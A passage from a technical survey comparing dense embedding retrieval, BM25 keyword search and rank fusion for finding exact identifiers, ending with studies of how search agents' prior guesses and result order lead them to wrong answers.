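One explanation for these results is that a single embedding can't hold enough detail to match rare phrases. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues, 2021) tested this by training a dense model to imitate BM25. The paper focused on questions such as "Who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones?", where DPR fails to match the character's name.

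They used 37 million sentences from Wikipedia as queries and ran BM25 on each. Its ten best passages became the positives, and five passages from further down its list became the negatives. The loss was the same as DPR's, so the main change was in what the model had to predict. They then joined the imitator's embedding to DPR's to make one longer embedding, and called the combined system SPAR. Its score is a weighted sum:

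sim_SPAR(q, p) = sim_DPR(q, p) + μ · sim_imitator(q, p)

Here μ sets the imitator's weight. On EntityQuestions, DPR reached 56.6%, BM25 70.8%, the imitator alone 68.4% and SPAR 73.6%. Chen and colleagues weight every question equally, while Sciavolino and colleagues weight every pattern equally, so their averages differ slightly. In a different test, Chen and colleagues shuffled the words of each question. The imitator's accuracy barely changed, from 60.9% to 60.8%, while DPR's fell from 77.4% to 69.4%. The imitator had learned to match words and mostly ignore their order, as BM25 does.

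A simpler design started DPR's normal training from the imitator's weights. It reached 78.1% on Natural Questions, about the same as ordinary DPR's 78.3%. Normal training seems to have overwritten most of the word matching, which suggests that the usual training task was more of an obstacle than the embedding format. SPAR avoids the problem by keeping the two models' embeddings separate, which doubles the size of the index.

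Shah and colleagues review a proof that, for any fixed embedding length, no query can return certain combinations of documents as its top results. This limit matters less for known-item search, which needs only one document. In principle, even an embedding of two numbers would be enough, if each document had its own point on a circle and each query pointed at the right one.

A more relevant limit affects systems that, like DPR, use dot products without scaling the embeddings to length 1. In these systems, a document whose embedding lies in the middle of the others can never come first for any query. Shah and colleagues write that this may affect a significant share of a collection. Scaling the embeddings prevents it.

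SPAR is strong evidence that dense retrieval can, in principle, match rare phrases. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether it could tell apart two codes that differ by one character. SPAR's dense imitator also only approximates BM25, and the two often rank results differently.

### Token amnesia

Ram and colleagues looked for the point where DPR loses a name. DPR is built on BERT, which was first trained to predict hidden words, and the part of the network that makes those predictions still works after DPR's training. The researchers fed DPR's embeddings into it to rank BERT's whole vocabulary for each text. The top-ranked words roughly show which words the embedding retains.

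Contrastive training teaches an encoder to preserve many of the words that people are likely to ask about. Ram and colleagues looked at the tokens that a question shares with the passage that answers it. Before training, 8% of them were among the top 20 tokens for the passage, and after training 53% were. This works well for ordinary questions, but the encoder would be unlikely to preserve a part number that never came up in a training question.

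DPR missed the right passage for the question "Where was Michael Jack born?", although the passage had his name in its title and said that he was born in Folkestone, England. The token "michael" ranked low for the passage's embedding, a problem Ram and colleagues call token amnesia.

To test whether the pattern was general, they took questions for which BM25 had ranked a correct passage in its top five. When DPR missed that passage, at least one of the tokens the passage shared with the question typically ranked much lower than when DPR found it. This is only a correlation, so they also restored the missing information by adding to each embedding a sum of vectors for the tokens in the text, with more weight on rare tokens. Without retraining the model, this raised DPR's accuracy on EntityQuestions from 49.7% to 65.4%. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 57.7% with equal weights and 65.2%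 with more weight on rare tokens.

These results make token amnesia a convincing explanation for many of DPR's failures on names. The correction is less promising for codes because it is a sum, so two part numbers made of the same fragments in a different order would get the same correction.

### Literal errors in short captions

DPR is an old and small model, so its failures might not apply to newer ones. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) tests encoders with up to 8 billion parameters, more than 70 times the size of DPR's. The researchers collected 3,024 short Chinese image captions and 404 search phrases, such as "watermelon" and "purple flower", and labelled the relevance of every caption to every phrase. The captions average about 31 tokens, so the encoders had little text to compress.

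The study calls it a literal error when an encoder fails to retrieve a caption that contains all or part of the search phrase word for word. Over-generalization, in which an encoder ranks captions about something merely related higher, is treated as a separate error. For example, a search for "subway" ranked captions about high-speed train tickets above captions that mentioned subway stations. Bigger models didn't always do better, and in one family of encoders the version with 0.1 billion parameters scored slightly higher than the one with 1.5 billion.

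The encoders were still better than keyword search overall. The best had an nDCG@10 (Kotte's ranking score) of 0.866, compared with 0.665 for BM25, the keyword method, and even the weakest beat BM25 by almost 0.10. Keyword search had the advantage only on the simplest queries, phrases that name a single thing or person, where BM25 beat one small encoder on 40% of queries and lost on 28%. Kotte doesn't report how many of the failures were literal errors, so these figures are only a rough guide to how common such errors are.

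The researchers then trained the small encoder on keywords and summaries that a language model had written for similar captions. Its score rose from 0.789 to 0.918, higher than any of the larger models. But its score fell from 0.646 to 0.602 on a product search test and from 0.699 to 0.652 on a video search test. The researchers call this trade-off the granularity dilemma. For example, one video query asked for the Chinese edition of the second season of the television show *Alone*. An encoder trained on keywords gave too much weight to "Season 2" or "Chinese" and did not rank the show first.

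The dilemma would be less serious for a bare part number, where there is only one thing to match. When a request mixes an identifier with other words, the encoder has to distinguish the term that identifies the item from the rest. The study shows that current encoders can miss an exact match even on easy material, such as "watermelon", a common word with a clear meaning, but it doesn't include any codes.

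### Near-copies of the right item

Many identifiers distinguish almost identical items, such as successive versions of a contract. The closest experiment, in *EXECRETRIEVAL* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026), uses 939 small programming tasks, each with one correct Python function and usually four incorrect ones. Each incorrect function is a copy of the correct one with a single deliberate mistake, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to". Kapoor and Khan ran all 4,694 functions to confirm which ones worked. Each query describes what the function should do.

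Google's Gemini Embedding 2, the best of the 23 embedding setups, had a correct function in its top ten for every query but ranked one first for only 33.1% of them. For the four leading models, between 91.5% and 99.4% of the wrong first results were faulty copies of the right function.

Picking at random among the five versions would be right 20% of the time. Gemini Embedding 2 did somewhat better, but Qwen3-Embedding-8B, another leading model, was right for only 21.4% of queries. In the median case, the correct function's cosine similarity was only 0.002 below that of its highest-scoring faulty copy.

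Kapoor and Khan also removed some of the copies and repeated the calculation. The table shows how often the first result was correct.

| Model | No faulty copies | One | Two | Three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 99.3% | 67.8% | 50.7% | 40.2% | 33.1% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 98.4% | 71.8% | 54.1% | 41.8% | 32.9% |
| Mistral Embed | 92.8% | 61.5% | 42.5% | 30.4% | 22.4% |
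| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 97.6% | 61.3% | 40.9% | 29.0% | 21.4% |

A single copy was enough to cause most of the problem. Across all the models, the embeddings failed to distinguish a copy from the original about as often when one character was changed as when more than 20 were.

This is strong evidence that a small change to a document may barely affect its position in the index, even when the change determines whether the document is useful. The experiment is weaker evidence about identifiers in the query. A description such as "return the lowest set bit" doesn't specify the character that differs, and all five versions of a function have the same name. BM25 did worse than every embedding model, ranking a correct function first for only 5.8% of queries. A user who types a part number, by contrast, supplies the characters that distinguish the item. Kapoor and Khan also planted the copies and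 don't know how often real collections contain them.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) suggests detecting this situation during a search by checking how similar the top results are to one another. If they are too alike, the system stops relying on embeddings and looks for an exact key instead.

Keyword search doesn't always beat embedding search when the query contains an exact name. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested queries that contain identifiers, though the task was to find the files a software change would affect, not a named item. One example describes the same change to the data library pandas in two ways. For a tidy description that begins with the function name "DataFrame.reset_index", BM25 ranked the right file first and the dense retriever ranked it seventh. The programmer's own title includes the same name but also the words "DOC" and "docs",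 which drew BM25 towards documentation files. For that title, BM25 ranked the right file eighth and the dense retriever ranked it first.

The dense retriever's advantage came mainly from queries that lacked the code's rare words. Xue and colleagues then had a language model guess which identifiers the code might contain and added the guesses to the query. This raised BM25's nDCG@10 by 0.11 to 0.19, while the dense retriever gained only a fraction as much from the same text.

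### Whether better training solves the problem

Evidence suggests that trained dense retrievers usually return a top passage that shares some wording with the query. Hofstätter, Craswell and colleagues (2022), in *Are We There Yet?*, checked almost 49,000 web questions for cases where the top passage had no token in common with the question. This happened for 46.5% of questions when the encoder had no retrieval training, and for 0.33% after ordinary contrastive training. With TAS-Balanced, one of the best training methods of the time, it happened for only 37 questions (about 0.08%), and human readers judged 62% of those passages relevant. For another 2.64% of questions, the top passage shared exactly one token.

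Sharing a token is a much easier test to pass than matching an identifier. The wrong Yamashita paper would pass because its title also ends in "after radical nephroureterectomy", and ROI Corporation's contract would pass on the words "non-disclosure agreement". The test counts fragments of words, so a part number with one wrong character would usually pass on the fragments it shares with the correct one. A test for identifiers would have to check whether the top result contains the complete string. Hofstätter and colleagues didn't need that check because a web question can have several good answers.

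They also found that TAS-Balanced beat BM25 on questions with very rare words, including words almost absent from its training. This counts against the view that embeddings lose every rare string. However, TAS-Balanced had trained on a large set of questions from the same source as the test. On unfamiliar questions, a model can do well in general and still have trouble with names. Ram and colleagues tested S-MPNet, then the best model of its size on a major benchmark. It matched BM25 on BEIR, a varied collection of search tasks, with an nDCG@10 of 0.431 against 0.429. But it found answers for only 57.6% of EntityQuestions, compared with 71.4% for BM25.

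Codes sometimes make dense search easier. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026) tested search systems for farming advice. Dense retrievers found the right document for only 9.3% of queries in farmers' everyday language, such as "leaves turning yellow", because the documents use scientific names. The same retrievers scored 97.0% on safety questions, which contained exact chemical codes and the names of crop varieties.

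Place names are another case where the loss is small. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) describes a system that matches different spellings of the same name. Embeddings can connect "OKC" with "Oklahoma City", which share no sequence of letters, but they may not connect the misspelling "Montegomery" with "Montgomery". When the researcher removed the system's letter comparison and let the embeddings supply more candidates, average accuracy stayed the same, though accuracy on place names given without a country or region fell by about one percentage point.

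These good and bad results are compatible if similar items are the main difficulty. In Kapoor and Khan's experiment, Gemini Embedding 2 was right 99.3% of the time until the collection contained a near-copy. A chemical code may be enough for a dense retriever to find the only document about that chemical. A parts catalog is harder, because the entries for two valves may differ by a single character.

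## What keyword search and combined search recover

A keyword index can distinguish two catalog entries that differ by one character because it treats them as different strings. But it ignores meaning, so it fails on some requests that an embedding would handle easily. Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the results. Merging can recover items that either search alone would miss, but it can also lose an exact match.

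### The inverted index

Before any search, software splits every document into tokens, usually whole words in lower case. It then builds an inverted index, a table that works much like the index at the back of a book. The table has one row for each distinct token, which lists the documents that contain the token, how often it occurs in each and often its positions.

At search time the system splits the query in the same way, fetches the matching rows and scores only the documents listed there. If a user types only a part number and no document contains it, there is no row to fetch and the result is empty. An empty result is correct for a missing item, but a dense retriever can return one only if the operator adds a cutoff. If the user also types "valve", every document containing that word becomes a candidate.

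### BM25 and the weight of a rare string

BM25 adds up a score for each query token t that occurs in document d:

BM25(q, d) = sum over tokens t of IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / L_avg))

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

IDF, or inverse document frequency, measures how rare the token is. N is the number of documents in the collection, and n is the number that contain the token. f is how often the token occurs in this document, L is the document's length, and L_avg is the average document length. The operator sets k₁, which limits the benefit of repeating a token, and b, which controls the penalty for long documents. Common values are 1.2 for k₁ and 0.75 for b.

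In a collection of a million documents, a code found in only one of them has a weight of ln(1 + 999,999.5 / 1.5) ≈ 13.4. A word found in 50,000 documents has a weight of ln(1 + 950,000.5 / 50,000.5) ≈ 3.0. The code therefore counts for about four and a half times as much as the word, without any training, whereas a learned prior usually favours what is common.

The second part of the formula equals 1 when a token occurs once in a document of average length. With the usual settings, it falls to 0.71 if the document is twice as long, and it never exceeds 2.2 no matter how often the token occurs.

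With these numbers, keyword search ranks the right page above the similar valve's page in the earlier example, where embeddings did the opposite. Suppose the query is "hydraulic valve" plus the part number, and "hydraulic" and "valve" each have a weight of 3.0. The right page is twice the average length because of its fitting instructions, so it scores (13.4 + 3.0 + 3.0) × 0.71 ≈ 13.8. The similar valve's page lacks the part number, so it can score at most (3.0 + 3.0) × 2.2 = 13.2, even if it repeats "hydraulic valve" in every line.

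The margin is small, and a longer query, such as one produced by query expansion, can erase it. Five ordinary words with a weight of 3.0 each together outweigh the code, so a page that matches all five will rank above a page of the same length that contains only the code.

### How keyword search misses an identifier

Keyword search can rank the wrong part first when the tokenizer breaks up a part number. Suppose the tokenizer splits RV-4471-B at the hyphens, giving "rv", "4471" and "b". If these occur in 2,000, 5 and 100,000 of a million documents, their weights are 6.2, 12.1 and 2.3. An average-length page for the right part scores 20.6, while the page for RV-4471-C matches two of the three fragments and scores 18.3. If the right page is twice the average length, its score drops to 14.6 and the wrong part ranks first. Some tokenizers also discard single letters, which makes the two part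 numbers identical.

Keeping the code whole in the index prevents this error, as does a phrase search, which returns only documents where the fragments appear next to each other in the original order. Splitting is still useful because it lets the words "reset index" match the function name "reset_index". Xue and colleagues found that splitting names this way improved BM25 on files cut into short pieces, although in Python searching whole files helped more.

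Differences in spelling and format cause the opposite problem. If the index keeps RV-4471-B whole and the user types RV4471B, the two strings have no token in common and the match fails. One remedy is to strip hyphens and spaces from both before comparing them. Another is to compare short sequences of characters (character n-grams). "Montgomery" contains eight three-letter sequences, and the misspelling "Montegomery" contains six of them. But RV4471B and RV4471C also share four of their five sequences, so a method that tolerates typing errors will tend to match wrong part numbers.

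An identifier may also appear in many documents besides the item it names. A paper's DOI is in the reference lists of papers that cite it, and a valve's part number may be in price lists and repair manuals. All these documents get the same rarity weight for the string, so other words and document length determine their order. Searching only the title or identifier field solves this if the collection has such a field. Statute sections are harder because many statutes have a section 4(2).

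Giving rare words more weight can also emphasize the wrong words. Xue and colleagues used descriptions of software changes as queries. In the web framework Django, these descriptions follow a form with standard headings and checkboxes. BM25 matched the form's words and returned the same few files for almost every query, while dense search largely ignored the form. BM25's nDCG@10 on Django fell to 0.010, close to the minimum of 0. The form's words were presumably rare in the program files, so BM25 gave them high weights even though they didn't describe the change.

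Finally, keyword search can miss a document that uses a different name from the one in the query. BM25 does not count "COVID-19" as a match for "2019-nCOV". Xue and colleagues examined 134 bug reports, most of which described a symptom. For 76% of the reports, a plain keyword search returned none of the right files in its top ten results.

### Reciprocal rank fusion

Hybrid retrieval merges a lexical and a dense ranking. The system can't simply add the two scores, because a BM25 score may be 14 or 40 while a cosine similarity is at most 1. Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF), which Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher introduced in 2009, avoids the problem by ignoring the scores and using only each document's position:

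RRF(d) = sum over the lists of 1 / (60 + rank of d in the list)

A document gets no score from a list that omits it. *Not All RAGs Are Created Equal* (Ke, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes 60 as the standard constant in research and industry. With that constant, first place is worth 1/61 (0.0164) and tenth place 1/70 (0.0143), so appearing in several lists counts for much more than ranking high in one.

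That rule is sensible for a topical search, where two methods that agree are probably right, but it can be a bad one for an exact identifier. Suppose the document with the requested code is first in the keyword list but absent from the dense list, so it scores 0.0164. A neighbour in tenth place in both lists scores higher, with 2/70 = 0.0286. The neighbour would still win from 61st place in both lists, with 2/121 = 0.0165. If each search returns 50 results, any document on both lists beats an exact match that is on only one.

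The original BM25 scores might have been 14 for the exact match and 5 for the neighbour. RRF discards that gap, which was the best evidence that the user wanted one particular document.

Changing the settings helps less than one might expect:

| Change | Exact match beats a neighbour in tenth place on both lists | Exact match beats a neighbour in second place on both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller constant in place of 60 | If it is below 8 | Never, for any constant above 0 |
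| More weight on the keyword list | If the weight is about 7 times the dense list's | If the weight is more than 61 times the dense list's |
| Longer dense list | If it includes the exact match at rank 22 or better | Only if the exact match is first or third there (third place gives a narrow win) |

A system can instead merge the scores after putting them on a common scale, as SPAR does with its weighted sum. This preserves the gap between scores, but the system has to compute both scores for every candidate, or the exact match will again get zero for the list it is missing from. The system can also pass all the results from both lists to a reranker, which keeps the exact match among the candidates but makes its final rank depend on another model.

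The only complete protection is a rule outside the ranking formula that puts a document first if its identifier field equals the string the user typed. Looking the identifier up in a registry avoids ranking altogether.

### Code search and the effect of tuning

It is unclear how often fusion loses an exact match in practice, because the recent comparisons measure average quality over many kinds of query. Xue and colleagues ran the most careful of these comparisons. Their main test used 1,265 descriptions of software changes from ten Python projects and counted the files each change had edited as the correct results. Some descriptions were edited problem statements, and the others were programmers' own text from 2022, 2023 and 2026.

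Xue and colleagues found that many earlier comparisons handicapped BM25 by giving it the same short pieces of text as the dense retriever. The table shows the dense retriever's lead over BM25 in nDCG@10, with negative values where BM25 scored higher.

| Queries | BM25 on 1,000-character pieces | BM25 on whole files | Whole files, plus identifiers guessed by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited statements | +0.121 | +0.034 | −0.081 |
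| Programmers' text, 2022 | +0.191 | +0.125 | −0.062 |
| Programmers' text, 2023 | +0.128 | +0.089 | −0.059 |
| Programmers' text, 2026 | +0.152 | +0.059 | −0.054 |

The likely reason is that a query's words are scattered through a file, so no short piece contains them all. The Evelozcity contract had the same problem, with the company's name in one passage and the answer in another. Xue and colleagues chose the whole-file setting using the test queries, which favours BM25 a little. Of the results in the last column, only BM25's lead on the edited statements was statistically clear.

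How researchers define a correct result also matters, because a benchmark that accepts near neighbours will favour the method that returns more of them. A test file is a near neighbour of the code it checks because it is about the same function but isn't the file that needs changing. For the edited statements, the dense retriever put a test file first 59% of the time, compared with 34% for BM25. When the scoring counted edited test files as correct, the dense retriever's lead over whole-file BM25 rose from 0.034 to 0.165.

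BM25 did best when the query and the right file shared a rare word. Xue and colleagues divided 604 queries into four groups by how rare the rarest shared word was. Dense search led whole-file BM25 by 0.125 in the group with the most common words and trailed it by 0.046 in the group with the rarest. The pattern is weak for individual queries. In a later test on other projects, it went in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

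One experiment provides evidence against the idea that dense search leads because it doesn't need the rare words. The researchers replaced the five rarest shared words in each query with made-up strings, which should have widened dense search's lead if it relied on general meaning alone. On the Python queries, the lead did not grow, and both methods lost between a third and almost half of their score. Either the dense retriever was also using the exact words, or the replacements had removed some of the meaning, which is possible because most of the replaced words were ordinary ones.

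RRF beat both methods on average. On the 604 queries, whole-file BM25 scored 0.507, dense search 0.550 and RRF 0.609. On 539 queries from other projects, which the researchers had set aside for a single final test, they scored 0.432, 0.533 and 0.551 respectively.

Choosing the better method for each query could in theory improve results further. A perfect choice on those 539 queries would have added 0.077 to the fused score, but the best of about 30 automatic selectors added only 0.005. Selectors may do better with identifiers, because a DOI or a part number is often recognizable from its format. The queries in this test were sentences about software, and nothing in their form shows which method will work better.

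### Searching for names in code completion

In *Better Call Grep*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an even simpler kind of lexical search. Grep tools scan files for a string without an index or rarity weights. A language model read the unfinished code before the cursor and wrote about ten grep commands. The system then ranked the matches and gave the best ones to a model that completed the line.

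The score is the percentage of lines that the model, DeepSeek-V3.2, completed exactly as the original programmer had. There were 2,665 tasks in Python and 2,139 in Java.

| Search method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 22.5 |
| BM25 | 25.0 | 29.6 |
| RLCoder, a trained retriever | 36.6 | 39.5 |
| Grep, basic version | 38.6 | 41.7 |
| Grep, improved version | 42.3 | 43.2 |

Grep and BM25 both match words, so the gap between them comes largely from the query. BM25 searched with the whole block of unfinished code, where the important name was one word among many. The grep commands mostly searched for a single method, class or variable name. In this case, a language model helped by picking out the identifier.

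Wang and colleagues also examined 643 tasks that basic grep failed and at least one other retrieval method solved. In roughly three quarters of them, grep had found the useful code but the model still got the line wrong. One cause was generic names such as "init", "config" and "run", which occur throughout a project. The basic version ranked matches by the share of words they had in common with the unfinished code, so passages full of common words pushed out the useful one. In the remaining quarter, grep never found the code, mainly because nothing in the unfinished code named or pointed to it.

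Using BM25's rarity weights to rank grep's matches raised the Python score only from 38.6 to 39.1, although those weights should fix the ranking problem. Merging overlapping passages, which had been filling the limited space with repeated text, raised it to 41.9. Therefore, either generic names were a smaller problem than the analysis suggests, or rarity weights don't solve it.

### Matching names with embeddings and characters

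Records of people and places resemble known items more than descriptions of software changes do. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* tests several ways of matching such records. One task takes North Carolina voters who had moved and uses their names and birth years to find their entries among a million later records. Two others match names written in six languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian, to their English forms. The table shows how often each method's top choice was correct.

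| Method | Voters (%) | People, organizations and places (%) | Place names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.6 | 67.4 | 73.1 |
| Character n-grams | 96.5 | 29.4 | 49.6 |
| Reranker | 93.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 |
| All scores combined | 97.8 | 73.6 | 81.2 |

The character method was the best single method when both records used the same alphabet and nearly the same spelling, but it was far behind across languages. Combining the scores worked best in every case. The system weights each method by how often its top result agrees with the majority, so a method that does badly on one task has little influence there.

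The system combines the top 30 candidates from the embeddings with the top 30 from the character comparison. On the validation data, this combined list included the right record for 92.8% of the people, organizations and places, compared with 91.2% for a list of 60 from the embeddings alone. For place names, the figures were 95.0% and 93.8%. These gains are small, but removing duplicates also made the combined list shorter, so the reranker had fewer records to process.

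The combined system still made many false links in the product tests. When a product in one table had no counterpart in another, the system linked it to a different product 73.3% of the time in one comparison and 52.9% in another. A simple spelling comparison did worse, at 83.3% and 76.0%. A rival program that had GPT-5.2 label pairs of records made far fewer false links, 3.3% and 8.3%, but it also missed more of the true matches. Approximate matching on characters thus loses the main safety feature of a keyword index, the ability to return nothing.

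### Fusion and reranking in two other tests

Ke and colleagues had a model write programs for 300 problems after reading three retrieved documents. The score is the percentage of working programs, with harder problems counting for more. It was 15.2 without retrieval, 38.0 with BM25, 35.6 with the best of six dense retrievers and 33.5 with RRF. Reranking BM25's results lowered its score to 33.4 with one reranker and 34.7 with another. Fusion therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement when one of the two lists is already better. The test measures only the finished programs, so it doesn't show whether fusion moved a particular document down.

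A test of literature search gave more favourable results. In *SoK*, a survey of AI in software security, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) built a search system for more than 50,000 sources and tested it on 79 queries. A language model graded the relevance of the results.

| Ranking | nDCG@10 | Relevant sources in the top ten | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.62 | 79% | 0.94 |
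| Dense, one embedding per source | 0.64 | 83% | 0.96 |
| Dense, one embedding per passage | 0.73 | 88% | 0.97 |
| RRF | 0.72 | 89% | 0.97 |
| RRF with a reranker | 0.75 | 90% | 0.97 |
| Trained combination | 0.79 | 92% | 0.99 |

Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. It was close to 1 for every method, so even BM25 nearly always ranked a relevant result at or near the top. But any relevant source counted, so the table is little evidence of how well each method finds a particular known item.

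Embedding passages separately helped about as much as fusion did, but Xue and colleagues found that BM25 worked best on whole files. A hybrid system may therefore need to divide documents differently for each search, since using the same short passages for both probably weakens the keyword search.

### Which method suits which query

When a query is just a code, and the collection stores that code in the same form, keyword search on whole strings should work best, and merging in dense search results can only add near matches. This expectation is based on the formula and on older tests that used rare names, such as EntityQuestions, because none of the 2026 comparisons used bare codes as queries.

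Keyword search also works well for a full title, even if each word is common. Of the two Yamashita papers, only the requested one has "relapse", "site" and "oncological" in its title. If both titles are in the index, BM25 should rank the requested one first by a wide margin. This works only if the requested title reaches the index unchanged.

Character n-grams suit queries with typing errors or small differences in format, preferably with a warning that the match is approximate. Translations, abbreviations and descriptions of a half-remembered item need embeddings, because the query may share no characters with the record.

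Requests that combine an identifier with a question are the hardest to handle. If someone asks about the termination terms in a particular contract, the system needs the exact name to find the contract and the meaning of the question to find the clause. If it searches for both at once, one can outweigh the other. It is safer to use the identifier to select the document and then run a hybrid search within it.

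## How a model's memory steers the search and the choice of result

Even when the search results include the right record, a language model still has to pick it, and its training often predisposes it toward a particular answer. In an agent, this predisposition can affect the search before any results arrive. Asked for an obscure paper, a model may recall a better-known one on the same subject, search for that instead, treat the snippets as confirmation and accept the familiar title when it appears.

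A model that gives a wrong answer from memory may have found the right evidence and overridden it, or it may never have found that evidence. The answer can look the same in both cases, but better search helps only if the evidence was missing. A wrong guess can cause either failure, because the model can use it to word the next query as well as to choose an answer.

### Planting a wrong guess

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, told these failures apart by running agents in small fictional worlds. A program generated the names, facts and documents, so no model could know the answers from training. Three documents supported the right answer, three supported a wrong one, and the rest were unrelated. An agent could make up to eight calls in total, each to a keyword search that returned up to three snippets or to a tool that opened one document.

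One question was who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, and the right answer was Dagny Vantiel. In some runs the user asked only the question. In others the user also said they thought it was Maren Corvane but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. The table compares these two conditions over about 200 worlds per model. "Found" means that the results included a document supporting the right answer. The last column covers only runs in which the agent opened such a document.

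| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Found, no guess → wrong guess | Opened, no guess → wrong guess | Gave the wrong name after opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |
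| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | 0% → 0% |

The two GPT models mostly failed to find the evidence. The share of Luna's queries that contained the wrong name rose from 14% to 79%, and keyword searches for that name returned documents about the wrong person. For the same reason, Xiao and Yu can't tell whether Luna favoured the guess or only repeated the user's words.

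Qwen3-Next usually had the right evidence in its results but didn't open it. GLM-5 and Haiku are the clearest cases of a guess overriding evidence, because they opened the right documents about as often as before but gave the wrong name more often. The figures in the last column are slightly too high because they count every wrong answer that mentions the name, including answers that don't choose it.

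Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss in accuracy, even though Opus 5 put the wrong name in more of its queries (29%, up from 16%). Searching for a guess therefore does no harm if the agent also reads the alternatives. A correct guess from the user improved accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points, depending on the model.

The main weakness of this experiment as evidence about memory is that the user supplied the guess, so the models may have deferred to the user. When Xiao and Yu instead asked the models to state their own hypothesis before searching, the change in accuracy ranged from −6.0 to +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's improvement was statistically clear. But the world was fictional, so the models' own guesses about it did not come from memory either. The experiment therefore shows how a wrong expectation can affect a search, but not how often such expectations come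 from memory.

Xiao and Yu also told some agents to search for evidence against their own leading hypothesis. This raised Sol's accuracy by 40.0 points and Luna's by 30.0, which would be expected if they had been missing that evidence. GLM-5 gained 30.1 points but opened hardly any more of the evidence, so the instruction seems to have changed how it weighed what it read. MiniMax opened the right documents more often but became 10.5 points less accurate.

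### The result at the top of the list

The order of search results can also create an expectation. In another set of worlds, Xiao and Yu kept the same three documents on the first page of results but swapped the positions of the two that supported the right and wrong answers. Putting the document that supported the wrong answer first made nine of the ten models more likely to give that answer, by 7.6 to 66.0 points. Too many responses were missing from the tenth, Claude Fable 5, to tell whether the same was true of it.

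Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in 43% of the runs in which it didn't open the right document, and in none of the 58 runs in which it did. MiniMax gave the wrong answer 66% of the time even after opening the right document. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, its order had a clear effect only on Qwen3-Next. That version of the test also removed the need to use calls to open documents, so it doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

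An embedding search that ranks a near neighbour above the right item may thus do more damage than its ranking score suggests, because the right item can go unread even when it is second on the list.

### Agents that stay with a wrong candidate

Outside such controlled settings, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Maze*, measured how often agents get stuck on a wrong answer. They ran four search systems, all using OpenAI's o3, on 300 questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. They counted a run as biased if at least half of its queries focused on one wrong candidate. Another copy of o3 labelled the runs, given the right answer and the list of queries. Depending on the system, 6.7% to 9.7% of runs were biased.

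Yen and colleagues give an example that asks for the birth name of someone who became a coordinator in 2012, had a child in the United States and released a debut single between 2010 and 2015. The person is the Kenyan actor Nick Mutuma, but the model kept searching for actresses from the Philippines. In one answer, it named the singer Angeline Quinto and claimed she fitted every clue, although the search results didn't support two of the four statements about her. Yen and colleagues attribute this kind of bias to misleading early results. However, the first query they list already contains "filipina", so part of the guess may have come from the model itself.

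The two systems with the most correct answers also overlooked the right answer more often than the others. In 26.0% and 30.7% of their runs, it appeared in the retrieved text but the agent didn't use it. These systems also ran longest and processed the most text, which gave them more chances both to find the answer and to miss it. The labels don't show whether an agent missed a name in a long record of searches or rejected it in favour of a remembered one.

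Yen and colleagues also suggest that agents often fall back on parametric memory when a search fails. They infer this from wrong answers containing statements that the retrieved text didn't support.

### What agents can answer without the evidence

In a study of 830 questions by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, memory rarely made up for a failure to retrieve the evidence. For 366 of the questions, some of the six agents retrieved a document sufficient to derive the answer and others didn't. Agents that retrieved one were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. Comparing agents on the same questions removes differences in difficulty, though the agents that missed the evidence may also have been weaker in other ways.

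Memory therefore rarely supplied right answers to these questions. It could still supply wrong ones, which the 2.2% doesn't measure. The questions were also hard ones that normally require long searches. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, GPT-5 did well without searching because nearly all the papers were famous, and memory is much less reliable for recent papers than for popular ones.

Memory can also help retrieval. An agent that recalls a likely answer can search for it by name and confirm it quickly. All six agents used the same search tool, but the average share of answer-containing documents they retrieved ranged from 52.0% to 78.7%, so the difference must come from their queries. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate skill at writing queries from knowledge of what to look for.

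They divide the errors much as Xiao and Yu do. For five of the agents, between 52% and 64% of the wrong or missing answers came from runs that never retrieved a sufficient document. In most of those runs, the agent didn't find even a partly useful document. The remaining errors came from runs where the agent retrieved a sufficient document but still failed. Some of these failures are trivial. About a fifth of the wrong answers from Kimi K2.6, one of the stronger agents, differed from the right one mainly in format or punctuation.

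In one case, a wrong interpretation of a clue steered the rest of the search. The task was to name the official bird of a state, and one clue was that the state borders a region of a neighbouring country. The correct answer is Idaho's mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 took the clue to mean that the state could be outside the United States, chose Uttarakhand in India, made the remaining clues fit and answered with the Himalayan monal. Kimi K2.6 went through candidate states one at a time and answered correctly with almost the same number of searches.

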